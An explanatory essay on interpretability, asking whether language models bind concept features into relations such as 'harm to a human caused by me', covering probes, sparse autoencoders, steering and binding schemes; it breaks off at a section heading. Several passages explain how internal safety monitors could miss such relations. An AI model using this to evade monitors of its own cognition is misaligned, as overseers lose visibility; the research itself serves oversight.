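# Can Learned Concept Features Be Composed into Relational Constraints Inside a Model?

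## What are concept features, and what would combining them into a relation mean?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Training sets its internal numbers, and no engineer writes its rules by hand, so finding out how a model arrives at an answer requires looking inside it. The field that does this is called mechanistic interpretability. Its aims include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and modifying their internal mechanisms, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025).

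Much of this work looks for concept features, which are patterns in a network's internal numbers that stand for something a person can name, such as harm, a human being, or the model itself. Many concepts that matter for safety are relations between these simpler ones. "I harm a human" and "a human harms me" use the same three concepts, and a monitor that cannot tell them apart is nearly useless for detecting harm that the model does. So it matters whether a network combines its features into relations, and in what form.

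### Features and the tools for finding them

As a model processes a text, each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers), called an *activation*, at each token. For the sentence "The nurse fell", a model with forty layers computes forty activations at "nurse" and forty more at "fell".

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers communicate in a transformer, the usual design for language models. Each token starts with a vector that represents only the token itself. Each layer then reads the running total, called the *residual stream*, computes something from it and adds the result back in. What one layer adds stays available unless a later layer cancels it, so an early layer might add "this is a person" at "nurse" and a much later one might use it. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. An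 attention head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. It determines which tokens to draw on separately from what to copy from them, so at "fell" a head might draw on "nurse" and copy only the fact that a person is involved.

Researchers have no agreed definition of "feature". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, mention three: any function of the input, any property a person can interpret, and anything an infinitely large network might dedicate a neuron to. A workable definition is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that activations encode, often as a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the word for relations as well as concepts, so "I harm a human" could itself be a feature.

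"As a direction" means the following. Write the activation as

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where each v is a fixed direction of length one that belongs to a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature at this token. The activation at "scalding" might contain a lot of a heat direction, some of a harm direction, and nothing of most others. To read a feature's strength, take the inner product of h with its direction. The claim that networks encode features as directions that add up is the *linear representation hypothesis*; its strong form covers all features, its weak form only some.

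The inner product gives a feature's exact strength only if the directions are at right angles to one another, and a space of n dimensions has room for only n such directions. Networks may get around this by *superposition*, which means representing more features than there are dimensions, with directions that partly overlap. This works well when few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, with strength t, a reading along its own direction gives t and readings along the other two give −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers all three strengths. But if all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel to zero, and no rule can distinguish that from nothing being active.

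A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. For example, they might collect activations from a thousand sentences, label each sentence by whether it describes an injury, and fit a linear rule that predicts the label from the activations. They can then use the rule to classify new sentences.

Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't require someone to think of the concept beforehand. An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. People then try to name a dictionary entry by looking at the texts on which it is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with up to 34 million entries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry responds to references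 to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Probes and SAEs read activations, while *steering* changes them along a chosen direction as the model runs, without changing its weights. A common method, described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples, then add a multiple of the difference between the averages to the residual stream. If the groups are cheerful and gloomy reviews, subtracting the gloomy average from the cheerful one gives a direction that should make the model's text more cheerful when added. Sentiment, truthfulness and refusal are standard targets for steering, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

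*Activation patching* also intervenes, but with an activation that the model itself has produced. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which the researcher stores activations from a run on one input, overwrites the matching activations in a run on another input with them, and observes the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which the researcher stores an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in", puts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. If it does, the activation carried enough information to cause the shift; otherwise, the information was somewhere else.

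### Relations, roles and binding

A *relation* connects two or more things, and it usually matters which thing plays which part. A *role* is a slot in a relation, and a *filler* is what occupies the slot. In "the dog bit the postman", the dog fills the role of *agent*, the one who acts, and the postman fills the role of *patient*, the one acted on. *Binding* means encoding which filler goes with which role, or which attribute goes with which entity. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) show that without binding, if the features red, green, apple and pear are all active at once, they don't indicate which fruit is red. Theorists have proposed several schemes that would prevent this ambiguity, such as multiplying each filler's vector by a vector for its role.

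Grammar is only a rough guide to roles such as agent and patient. "I harmed the man" and "the man was harmed by me" have different subjects but the same agent and patient. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses subject, verb and object as the roles in sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". In active sentences like that one, the subject is the agent and the object is the patient, so evidence about one pair cannot by itself settle questions about the other.

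"Harm to a human caused by me" has four parts: a harmful event, a patient who is human, an agent who is the model, and a causal link between what the agent does and the event. Written out in the manner of logic, it becomes

harm(e), undergoes(x, e), human(x), does(me, a), causes(a, e)

or in words: e is a harmful event, x undergoes it, x is human, the model performs an act a, and a causes e. The repeated letters do the binding. Strike them out and what remains is a list (harm, human, me, an act, a cause) that fits "a human harms me" just as well.

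The agent and the causal link are distinct. If a model tells a user the wrong dose of a medicine and the user takes it, the user performs the act that does the damage, but the model's answer is one of the causes. People disagree about how direct such a link has to be and what counts as harm, though the structure is the same whichever view one takes. "Me" stands for the model that is processing the text, whereas "I" in that text often refers to somebody else, as when a user types "I hurt my brother".

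To test whether a model represents this relation or only the concepts in it, we need a *contrast set*, which is a group of sentences that share concepts but differ in one respect, such as who fills which role. These seven sentences are enough, where "I" refers to the model.

| Sentence | Harmful event | Patient | Agent | Does the model cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I harm a human | occurs | a human | the model | yes |
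| A human harms me | occurs | the model | a human | no |
| Someone else harms a human | occurs | a human | a third party | no |
| I harm an animal | occurs | an animal | the model | yes |
| I prevent harm to a human | does not occur | a human, spared | the model, as preventer | no, it averts it |
| A human is harmed while I am uninvolved | occurs | a human | unspecified | no |
| Harm is only discussed | none reported | none | none | no |

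Crude detectors fail predictably on these seven sentences. One that responds to harm as a topic will respond to all of them. Requiring a mention of both a human and the model removes some false alarms, but the detector still accepts "a human harms me" and "I prevent harm to a human". It even accepts "a human is harmed while I am uninvolved", because the model is mentioned there, although only as uninvolved.

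Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of a feature for deception, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The same caution applies to a feature for harm. Wattenberg and Viégas sort features by whether they concern the input, an intermediate step, or the output the network is about to produce. A harm feature that concerns the input would respond to a crime novel. Constraining a model's conduct requires a feature tied to what the model is about to do, but both kinds of feature could easily get the same label.

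### Three ways a model could handle the concept

The simplest possibility is a dedicated feature, such as a direction that is active for "I harm a human" and for nothing else in the contrast set. Such a feature would be convenient to monitor, but representing every relation this way would take too many features. Zhang and McCoy build their sentences from 5 verbs and 77 occupations, which can serve as subject or object. That allows nearly 30,000 different sentences, each of which would need its own feature. With binding, vectors for 82 words and 3 roles are enough. This is a reason to doubt that a model has a dedicated feature for every relation it can express, but it could still have a few for relations that come up constantly in training, and harm done by an AI assistant might plausibly be one.

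Alternatively, the network could bind parts to reusable roles. It would have one encoding of "human", one of "animal" and one of "me", and any of them could fill the agent role or the patient role. "I harm a human" and "a human harms me" would use the same encodings in different roles. Replacing "human" with "animal" in the patient role would turn "I harm a human" into "I harm an animal" without requiring a new feature.

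Alternatively, the model may assemble the relation only when something calls for it. Until then the parts would stay unbound, with information about the agent at one token, the harm at another and the human at a third. The order of the tokens would still be available, so no information would be lost, but no single activation would contain the relation. When a question such as "who got hurt?" arrived, attention heads would gather the parts and later layers would work out the answer. Such a model could answer every question about the seven sentences correctly, which could lead people to infer that it represents the relation as a unit. This is a problem for safety because a monitor that looked for that unit before the question came would not find it.

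A network could use more than one of these arrangements. It could leave parts unbound in early layers, bind them in later layers, and have dedicated features for a few common combinations.

### What would count as a composed unit

A composed unit, whether it is a dedicated feature or a bound structure, should pass three tests.

*Readability*: one can decode the relation from activations, and the decoder separates it from the rest of the contrast set.

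*Reuse* means that what works for the fillers used in fitting also works for new ones. A readout fitted on sentences about nurses, drivers and children should still work on sentences about a welder.

*Selective control*: changing the unit changes that relation and nothing else.

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, already tests for this kind of selectivity. An intervention on a feature should change the attribute the feature is supposed to encode (cause) and leave the other attributes unchanged (isolation). *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French. For harm, suppressing the unit should change how the model handles "I harm a human". It should not change how the model handles "someone else harms a human" or "I harm an animal", or affect its ability to discuss harm.

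Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, drew up a similar list from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. They test whether a concept counts as the same in all its instances, whether removing one constituent leaves an empty slot and an intact remainder (as in "__ loves Mary"), and whether the removal has the right effect on behaviour. Their composite concepts are plain conjunctions of visual properties, such as a shape with a kind of outline, and they note that their tests do not cover structures in which argument order matters. Argument order does matter in harm, so the contrast set has to include reversed roles.

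Readability is by far the easiest of the three to establish, but it does not imply the other two, for several reasons. One is that a sufficiently powerful probe with access to all the tokens can compute "I harm a human" from unbound parts, so its success shows only that the parts were there. Restricting the probe to linear rules guards against this, but a linear probe can fail even when the information is present, so its failure is weak evidence of absence. Shi and colleagues consider two independent on-off features that share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. When both features are rare, a rule that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is almost always right. Yet the best linear rule leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare they are.

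A relation can also be readable from a network that has no reusable feature for it. Imagine a network with separate, unrelated features for "I harm a nurse", "I harm a driver" and "I harm a child". A linear probe can add the three up and score perfectly on sentences about nurses, drivers and children, including ones it wasn't trained on. But it will fail on "I harm a welder", because it has only learned a list of specific cases. Testing it on new sentences about nurses, drivers and children would never reveal this.

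Control needs separate evidence, because information can be present in a model without affecting its behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A walker navigates using only the information about the streets. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause the behaviour. A probe tests only the first condition. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) likewise argues that a probe cannot determine whether a task needs the property it decodes. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, the lowest being that some decoder does better with the activation than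 without it. Evidence that an intervention changes behaviour through the claimed pathway belongs to the fifth level. Selective control requires that evidence and an absence of side effects.

Even when a model uses a feature, the direction a probe finds for it may not be the one that most affects the output. Wattenberg and Viégas give a hypothetical example about toxic text that also applies to harm. Suppose a layer adds to each token's residual stream a transformed copy of the previous token's, giving tᵢ + A·tᵢ₋₁ for some fixed matrix A. If v is the harm direction, harm can now appear as v (the current word is harmful) or as Av (the previous word was). A probe trained at a neutral final word will learn Av, because the signal is there, and it may be very accurate. Yet subtracting Av from every token may do little to reduce harm in the output if the next word depends mainly on v. The best intervention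 would probably subtract some of both, in proportions that can be found only by experiment.

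## Why does adding features lose who did what to whom?

Suppose a model has one direction for harm, one for itself and one for human beings, and represents a sentence by adding up the directions of the concepts in it. Then

"I harm a human" = me + harm + human

"A human harms me" = human + harm + me

Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate the problem with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. If a model represents each sentence by adding the feature vectors for "duck," "capybara" and "perched on," both sentences get the same vector, because addition ignores order. Better training or a more sophisticated probe would not help. No probe can separate two sentences with identical activations, and no steering vector can suppress one while leaving the other alone.

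Addition loses grouping as well as order. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) writes this as (a + b) + (c + d) = (a + c) + (b + d), so you can't tell from the sum whether a belongs with b or with c. This is usually called the superposition catastrophe, and Greff and colleagues trace a simple form of it to 1961. "Superposition" here means adding vectors, whereas in the previous section it meant fitting more features into a space than it has dimensions.

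Feature strength is an unreliable way to mark the agent in a plain sum, because it already expresses how much of a feature is present. Suppose the agent is always added at double strength. "I harm a human" would then be 2·me + harm + human, which differs from the sum for "a human harms me", but an agent that the model represents only weakly would look like a patient. A more robust scheme has to change the direction of "me" when it is the agent, while keeping it recognisable as "me".

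### A challenge to neural networks, and a reply

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used this kind of problem to argue that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought. They start from a property they call *systematicity*, which means that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Learning from a phrase book lacks this property, because one can memorise any phrase without learning the next one.

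They explain systematicity by saying that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, are made of the same parts. In a computer that manipulates symbols, the expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and a rule such as "from P and Q, infer P" applies to anything of that form. The nodes of a network don't have parts in this sense. A researcher can label one node "A and B" and another "A", but the labels don't affect how the network runs. So a network could have a node for "John loves the girl" and no node for "the girl loves John".

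They also consider fixing this by putting the role into the feature. "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, and "Mary loves John" becomes a different set. But John-agent is now a primitive feature, no more closely related to John-patient than to "has a handle". This leaves unexplained why a mind that has one should also have the other. Of the three tests of a composed unit, such features may pass readability, but there is no reason to expect reuse.

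Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could simulate a symbol-processing computer. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes the resulting dilemma for network theories: one that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to that hypothesis. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn that researchers had already tried many times to build structured representations in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

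The dilemma matters a great deal for theories of the mind but much less for interpretability. Anyone trying to find "harm to a human caused by me" inside a language model would welcome evidence that the model implements a symbol system. Two requirements from the 1988 paper still apply to interpretability. The same parts must be able to appear in different arrangements, and some mechanism must make those arrangements generally available.

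Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, began as a response to that paper. His proposal is to give every role a vector too, multiply each filler by its role, and add up the products. The multiplication is the *tensor product*, written ⊗. For two vectors it is the table of all products of an entry of one with an entry of the other. A structure with fillers f₁, f₂, … in roles r₁, r₂, … becomes

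f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let me = (1, 0), human = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). A filler and a role can have the same numbers because they belong to different spaces. The product me ⊗ agent is a two-by-two table with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and human ⊗ patient has its 1 in the bottom right. Adding them gives the table for "I harm a human". For "a human harms me", the products are human ⊗ agent and me ⊗ patient, which fill the other two corners. (The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out.)

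| | "I harm a human": first column | second column | "A human harms me": first column | second column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second row | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the table by the agent vector gives the agent, an operation called *unbinding*. For "I harm a human", the first row gives 1·1 + 0·0 = 1 and the second gives 0·1 + 1·0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for "me". The same calculation on the other table gives (0, 1), the vector for "a human". Multiplying from the other side by a filler gives the filler's role. For "I harm myself", multiplying by "me" gives agent + patient, because "me" has both roles.

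Unbinding is exact in this example because the role vectors are at right angles. If patient were (0.6, 0.8) instead, it would overlap with agent, and multiplying the table for "I harm a human" by the agent vector would give me + 0.6·human, so some of the patient would leak into the answer. Smolensky shows that the size of this leak depends on the angle between the two roles and their relative lengths. He also shows that the leak can be removed as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, because each role then has an unbinding vector that gives 1 with that role and 0 with all the others. For agent, that vector is (1, −0.75), and multiplying the table by it returns exactly (1, 0), the vector for me.

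Exact unbinding is impossible when there are more roles than dimensions, but the scheme degrades slowly. If the role vectors are random directions in N dimensions, the average leak from one role into another shrinks as 1/√N. The scheme can therefore hold a number of bindings proportional to √N before the total leak is as large as the correct answer. By Smolensky's formula, that number is about 40 for a thousand dimensions. He calls this estimate very conservative because it adds the absolute sizes of errors that would partly cancel.

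Tensor products supply the shared parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. The vector for "me" is the same in both sentences, and a system that can multiply any filler by any role can represent any sentence it already represents with the roles swapped. However, this shows only that a network *could* work this way. A trained network might have learned the right products for common fillers but not for rare ones, which would leave the kind of gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds don't have. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces the general operation, and some of them fit tensor products to the activations of real models.

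### Keeping the roles without the extra dimensions

The product of a 4,000-entry filler vector and a 4,000-entry role vector has 16 million entries. A handful of roles needs only a handful of role dimensions, so the product could be far smaller in practice, but it would still be larger than the filler. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a transformer that stored such products there would have to fit them into the space it already uses for everything else.

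*Matrix binding* stays within that space. To represent the ordered pair (x, y), choose two fixed matrices A and B and compute

r = Ax + By

Suppose r = Ax + By, where A and B are matrices, x is the agent and y is the patient. Then "I harm a human" is A·me + B·human, and the reverse is A·human + B·me. The inner product of r with A·human tests whether the agent is human, and the inner product with B·human tests whether the patient is. The tensor product with a fixed list of roles is a higher-dimensional version of this scheme, because multiplying a filler by a fixed role vector is a linear operation on the filler, which a matrix can perform.

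Saving space this way can give different meanings the same vector. Suppose A leaves vectors unchanged and B rotates them by a quarter turn, sending (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). With the two-dimensional fillers from before, "me as patient" is now (0, 1), the same vector as "human as agent". Worse, "I harm a human" becomes (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (0, 0), which is what the model would have if nobody had done anything. These collisions become rare with thousands of dimensions. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that if A and B are random rotations and the original features are nearly at right angles, the transformed features will be too. But the space now has to hold twice as many features, which makes every reading a little noisier, and longer lists add more noise.

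The same method can represent nesting. Use M₁ for the agent and M₂ for whatever the agent acts on or thinks about. "The nurse fears that I harm a human" becomes

M₁·nurse + M₂(M₁·me + M₂·human) = M₁·nurse + M₂M₁·me + M₂M₂·human

leaving out the verbs. The model appears under M₂M₁, as the agent of something the nurse only fears, and not under M₁, as the agent of the main clause. A monitor could use this difference to tell harm from the fear of harm.

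Matrix binding also has an obvious parallel in transformers, where an attention head multiplies what it copies from one token by a matrix before adding it at another. One can think of each matrix as defining a slot, with all the slots overlapping in the same space. Wattenberg and Viégas call the parallel suggestive but inexact because the layers include nonlinear steps, a single head's matrix covers only a few dimensions, and nothing guarantees that different heads' matrices keep their outputs apart.

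Another family of schemes, *vector symbolic architectures*, sets up vectors so that one can calculate with them as if they were symbols. Many begin from the tensor product and squeeze it back to the original size. Tony Plate's method uses *circular convolution*, which adds up the entries of the product table along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. For two-dimensional vectors,

(a, b) ⊛ (c, d) = (ac + bd, ad + bc)

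With the fillers and roles from the table above, "I harm a human" becomes (2, 0) and "a human harms me" becomes (0, 2), so the compression preserves who harms whom. But "I harm myself" and "a human harms a human" both become (1, 1), even though their full tables differ. With long random vectors, two sentences are very unlikely to get exactly the same result, but unbinding returns only a noisy copy of the filler, which one then has to match against a list of known vectors.

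To record the order of two vectors x and y made of zeros and ones, one can rearrange the entries of y by a fixed permutation P and add the result to x, with 1 + 1 = 0. Adding P(y) again recovers x. Without the permutation, the order would be lost because x + y = y + x, as in ordinary addition.

According to *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017), a bound pair in such schemes has low similarity to either of the vectors it combines. This makes the pair hard to find with ordinary tools. For example, a probe trained on sentences that merely mention humans would find the direction for "human", which may barely overlap with "human" bound to the patient role. A low probe reading would then be weak evidence that no human was involved.

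Sources differ on whether transformers do anything of this kind. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) describes attention as essentially binding keys to values and superposing the results. A *key* is a vector that a token offers for matching, a *value* is the information it passes on if it matches, and a *query* is what the reading token compares with the keys. If attention simply weighted each value vᵢ by the inner product of its key kᵢ with the query q, the output would be

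Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ) q

which is exactly Smolensky's unbinding, with keys as roles and values as fillers. Real attention exponentiates the weights and makes them add up to one, so the match is only approximate. Wattenberg and Viégas are more cautious, and think that tensor schemes have no obvious counterpart in current architectures. Both descriptions can be right. The table Σ vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ appears in the algebra, but standard attention never has to write it into an activation, since each key and value stays with its own token until a query arrives. A model could therefore unbind roles correctly without there being any one place where a monitor could find the bound relation.

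A network can also record a relation by *reference*. In "I harmed a human", the word "human" is the fourth token. The activation at "harmed" could contain a *pointer*,

t₂ + A_agent·p₁ + A_patient·p₄

where t₂ is the activation at the verb and p₁ and p₄ are vectors for positions one and four. Alternatively, two tokens could share a tag. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as a matrix A_id that picks out part of each activation, such that tokens i and j belong together if A_id·tᵢ ≈ A_id·tⱼ. Experiments on language models have found signs of both mechanisms. Neither reveals much at a single token. The pointers at "harmed" would be the same in "Nurses harmed a human", and to learn who did the harm one has to go and look at position one.

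### Roles need events

Every scheme so far can represent one event. Texts usually describe several, and then roles alone are not enough. An example is "I fed the dog. The dog bit the user", where "I" is the model and the user is human. Suppose the model binds each filler to its role with a tensor product and adds all the bindings into one vector. The columns below show the bindings for each event and the total.

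| | Feeding: agent | Feeding: patient | Biting: agent | Biting: patient | Total: agent | Total: patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| me | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A monitor that has only the total can correctly detect that the model is an agent, that a human is a patient and that harm occurs, even though the model harmed nobody. The total is also the same for "I bit the user. The dog fed itself", where the model harmed a human, and for "I bit the dog. The dog fed the user", where it harmed an animal. Adding the directions for feeding and biting doesn't help, because both events happen in all three stories.

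Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem against role features. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" yields the same set of features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as "agent of loving Mary", would distinguish them, but then the number of primitive features approaches the number of sentences in the language. Smolensky notes that his scheme can also mix up structures when they are added together. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", the strings ab and cd have the same sum as ad and cb.

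His remedy is to give roles their own structure. The general agent role can be replaced by a role for the agent of a biting, which is the product of a vector for biting and a vector for agent. The dog in the example becomes dog ⊗ bite ⊗ agent, and the model becomes me ⊗ feed ⊗ agent. This separates the three stories but fails when the same verb occurs twice. For example, "I harmed the dog. The dog harmed the user" has exactly the same bindings as "I harmed the user. The dog harmed itself".

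Multiplying the whole relation together does better. Smolensky represents "a is to the left of b" by left-of ⊗ a ⊗ b, and by the same method the first of those two stories is

harm ⊗ me ⊗ dog + harm ⊗ dog ⊗ user

while the second is harm ⊗ me ⊗ user + harm ⊗ dog ⊗ dog. Each product now covers a complete event, so nothing can migrate from one event to the other.

Even very specific features do not capture relations between events. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe in a footnote that such features cannot distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". "Harm to a human caused by me" also includes a causal relation. In the earlier case of the wrong dose, the representation has to identify the model's answer as the cause of the injury.

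One way to do this is to give each event a vector, like the letter e in the logical formula, and bind every filler to both a role and an event. The feeding and biting columns of the table would then stay separate. Unbinding the biting event would return only its two columns, and unbinding the agent from those would return the dog. A causal link could take the two event vectors as fillers, one as cause and one as effect. This extension of Smolensky's recursive products is mathematically possible, but each additional factor multiplies the number of dimensions or, after compression, adds noise.

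A transformer may avoid some of this because it has a separate activation for each token. It could keep the participants in the feeding at "fed" and those in the biting at "bit". The difficulty returns when later layers collect information about the whole passage at one token, such as the last one before the model answers. Researchers often place probes there too. So a test of whether a model represents this relation should include passages with two events, in which the model is the agent of one and a human is the patient of the other.

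### What composition would do to the search for features

Wattenberg and Viégas predict that if networks do combine features in these ways, researchers who look for features one at a time will run into three kinds of problems.

They call the first *echo features*. Suppose a network has m features v₁, …, vₘ and represents pairs as z = x + Ay, where x and y are each a sum of a few features and A is a random matrix. The transformed features Av₁, …, Avₘ will be nearly at right angles to the originals. A sparse autoencoder trained on many such vectors z is then likely to find 2m directions,

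v₁, …, vₘ, Av₁, …, Avₘ

and list "human" twice, once for each position in the pair. With triples it would find three copies.

The duplicates could help with detecting harm, since "human as patient" is much closer to what a monitor needs than "human" is. But the dictionary would list the two entries as unrelated, like John-agent and John-patient in Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection. The matrix A relates them, and it isn't in the dictionary. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that finding one matrix that maps a large number of entries onto their partners would be strong evidence for this kind of composition. Researchers could also use that matrix to predict the echo of a concept they had never looked at in that role, which is the test of reuse.

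The opposite problem, which the paper calls *dark matter*, is that dictionaries may miss relations altogether. If the network uses a compressed tensor product, every pair of features vᵢ and vⱼ has its own direction, so m features give m² possible directions. Ten thousand concepts would give a hundred million pairs, most of which would hardly ever occur. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring architecture", each concept may be common enough for a dictionary to pick up, but the combination may be too rare. If two concepts each occur independently in one text in a thousand, both occur in only one text in a million. Rare combinations are a particular worry for safety, because examples of an AI system seriously harming a person should be rare in ordinary training text.

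Shared tags could also go undetected because a tag matters only by whether it is close to another tag in the same text. The tag that links "me" to "harmed" in one passage might link "dog" to "fed" in the next. There would then be no fixed direction for a particular relation that a dictionary or an ordinary probe could detect.

The third prediction is the mismatch between reading and steering in the toxic-text example from the previous section, which Wattenberg and Viégas call a *predict/control discrepancy*. There, v stands for toxicity in the current word and Av for toxicity in the previous one. Write x for the activation at a token and ⟨x, v⟩ for its inner product with v. Researchers who train a probe on many tokens would probably get

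P(x) = ⟨x, v + Av⟩

and researchers who train only on a harmless final word would get

Q(x) = ⟨x, Av⟩

Both probes might predict toxic text well. Suppose that the toxicity of the next word depends on 0.9⟨x, v⟩ + 0.1⟨x, Av⟩, that both inner products are 1 at some token, and that v and Av are at right angles. Removing the direction that Q found, by replacing x with x − Av, lowers the total only from 1 to 0.9. Replacing x with x − v lowers it to 0.1. We can't infer the best values of c₁ and c₂ in the combined edit x − c₁v − c₂Av from Q's accuracy.

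The weights 0.9 and 0.1 are invented. Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural and say the arguments often rely on idealised settings, such as random matrices and features that occur independently. They cite several earlier reports in which the best direction for prediction differed from the best one for steering. But those reports don't show that composition was the cause, since the directions could also differ because the probe relied on a correlate that the model never uses. They propose, among other tests, building artificial activations with a known binding scheme, training a dictionary on them and checking whether echoes appear or combinations go missing.

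## How far are concepts and relations represented linearly?

The binding schemes in the previous section all multiply or rotate fixed directions, such as one for "me" and one for "human". Most probes and steering vectors also assume that concepts are directions. So it matters how many of a model's concepts are directions, and whether relations are linear in any similar sense.

### What "linear" can mean

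The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that all features are directions, so a single feature that isn't a direction refutes it. The weak form is that only some features are directions. This is very hard to refute because, as Lee and colleagues observe, a defender can always reply that the hypothesis didn't cover the feature in question.

Park and colleagues (2024) made the hypothesis more precise. They started from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, and separated three claims:

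- *Shared subspace*: the differences within the pairs, such as queen − king, all lie in one small subspace. In the simplest case they all point the same way.
- *Measurement*: a linear probe can read the concept.
- *Intervention*: adding a vector changes the concept.

In the toxic-text example, the best direction for measurement was a poor one for intervention. Park and colleagues prove that the three claims agree under a suitable inner product, but their proof covers only the last layer. That layer is special because the model scores each possible next word there by taking the inner product of the activation h with a fixed vector u for that word. This gives

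log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

so adding a vector v to h shifts the log odds by exactly v · (u_queen − u_king), whatever the sentence was. No such formula holds for earlier layers, because many nonlinear steps lie between them and the output. Yet experiments usually find the most accurate probes and the most effective steering in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem.

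### Linear for which feature, in which model?

According to Lee and colleagues, the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in two new papers in 2022 and in 447 in 2025. Many of those papers invoke the hypothesis only to justify a linear method. Lee and colleagues argue that no one can say whether the hypothesis is true without specifying a model, a layer, a definition of the feature and a dataset. For particular combinations of these, researchers have found linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the latitude and longitude of places.

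Changing any of the four can change the result. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test (man is to woman as king is to what?) and less than 30% in a larger one. "Gender" means the step from king to queen in one study and assumptions about nurses in another, so a direction for the first is not evidence of a direction for the second. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked two models what tense a sentence is in. For each model, they fitted a linear map that predicts its answer from its activation on the sentence alone. The KL divergence between predicted and actual answer probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match, was about 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

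How accurately a linear probe reads a feature can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. Nanda and colleagues (2023), whose results Lee and colleagues summarise, studied a small GPT model trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. They tested whether linear probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations. Probes for "black" and "white" were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent) reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers.

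Simple algebra explains how this can happen. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 if that player is black and −1 if white. The disc is black when m and t are equal, so the product m·t gives its colour. If the model stores m and t as two directions, black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so any linear rule gives the same average reading for black and white discs. A linear probe therefore can't separate the colours, even though m and t together determine them.

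Similarly, a model might represent the agent of harm as "the current speaker" rather than "the assistant". A probe for "the assistant is the agent" could then fail on dialogues where the speakers alternate, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent who did what.

The Othello accuracies are evidence of what Lee and colleagues call the *formation* of a representation, but not of its *use* by the model.

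### Circles, helices and onions

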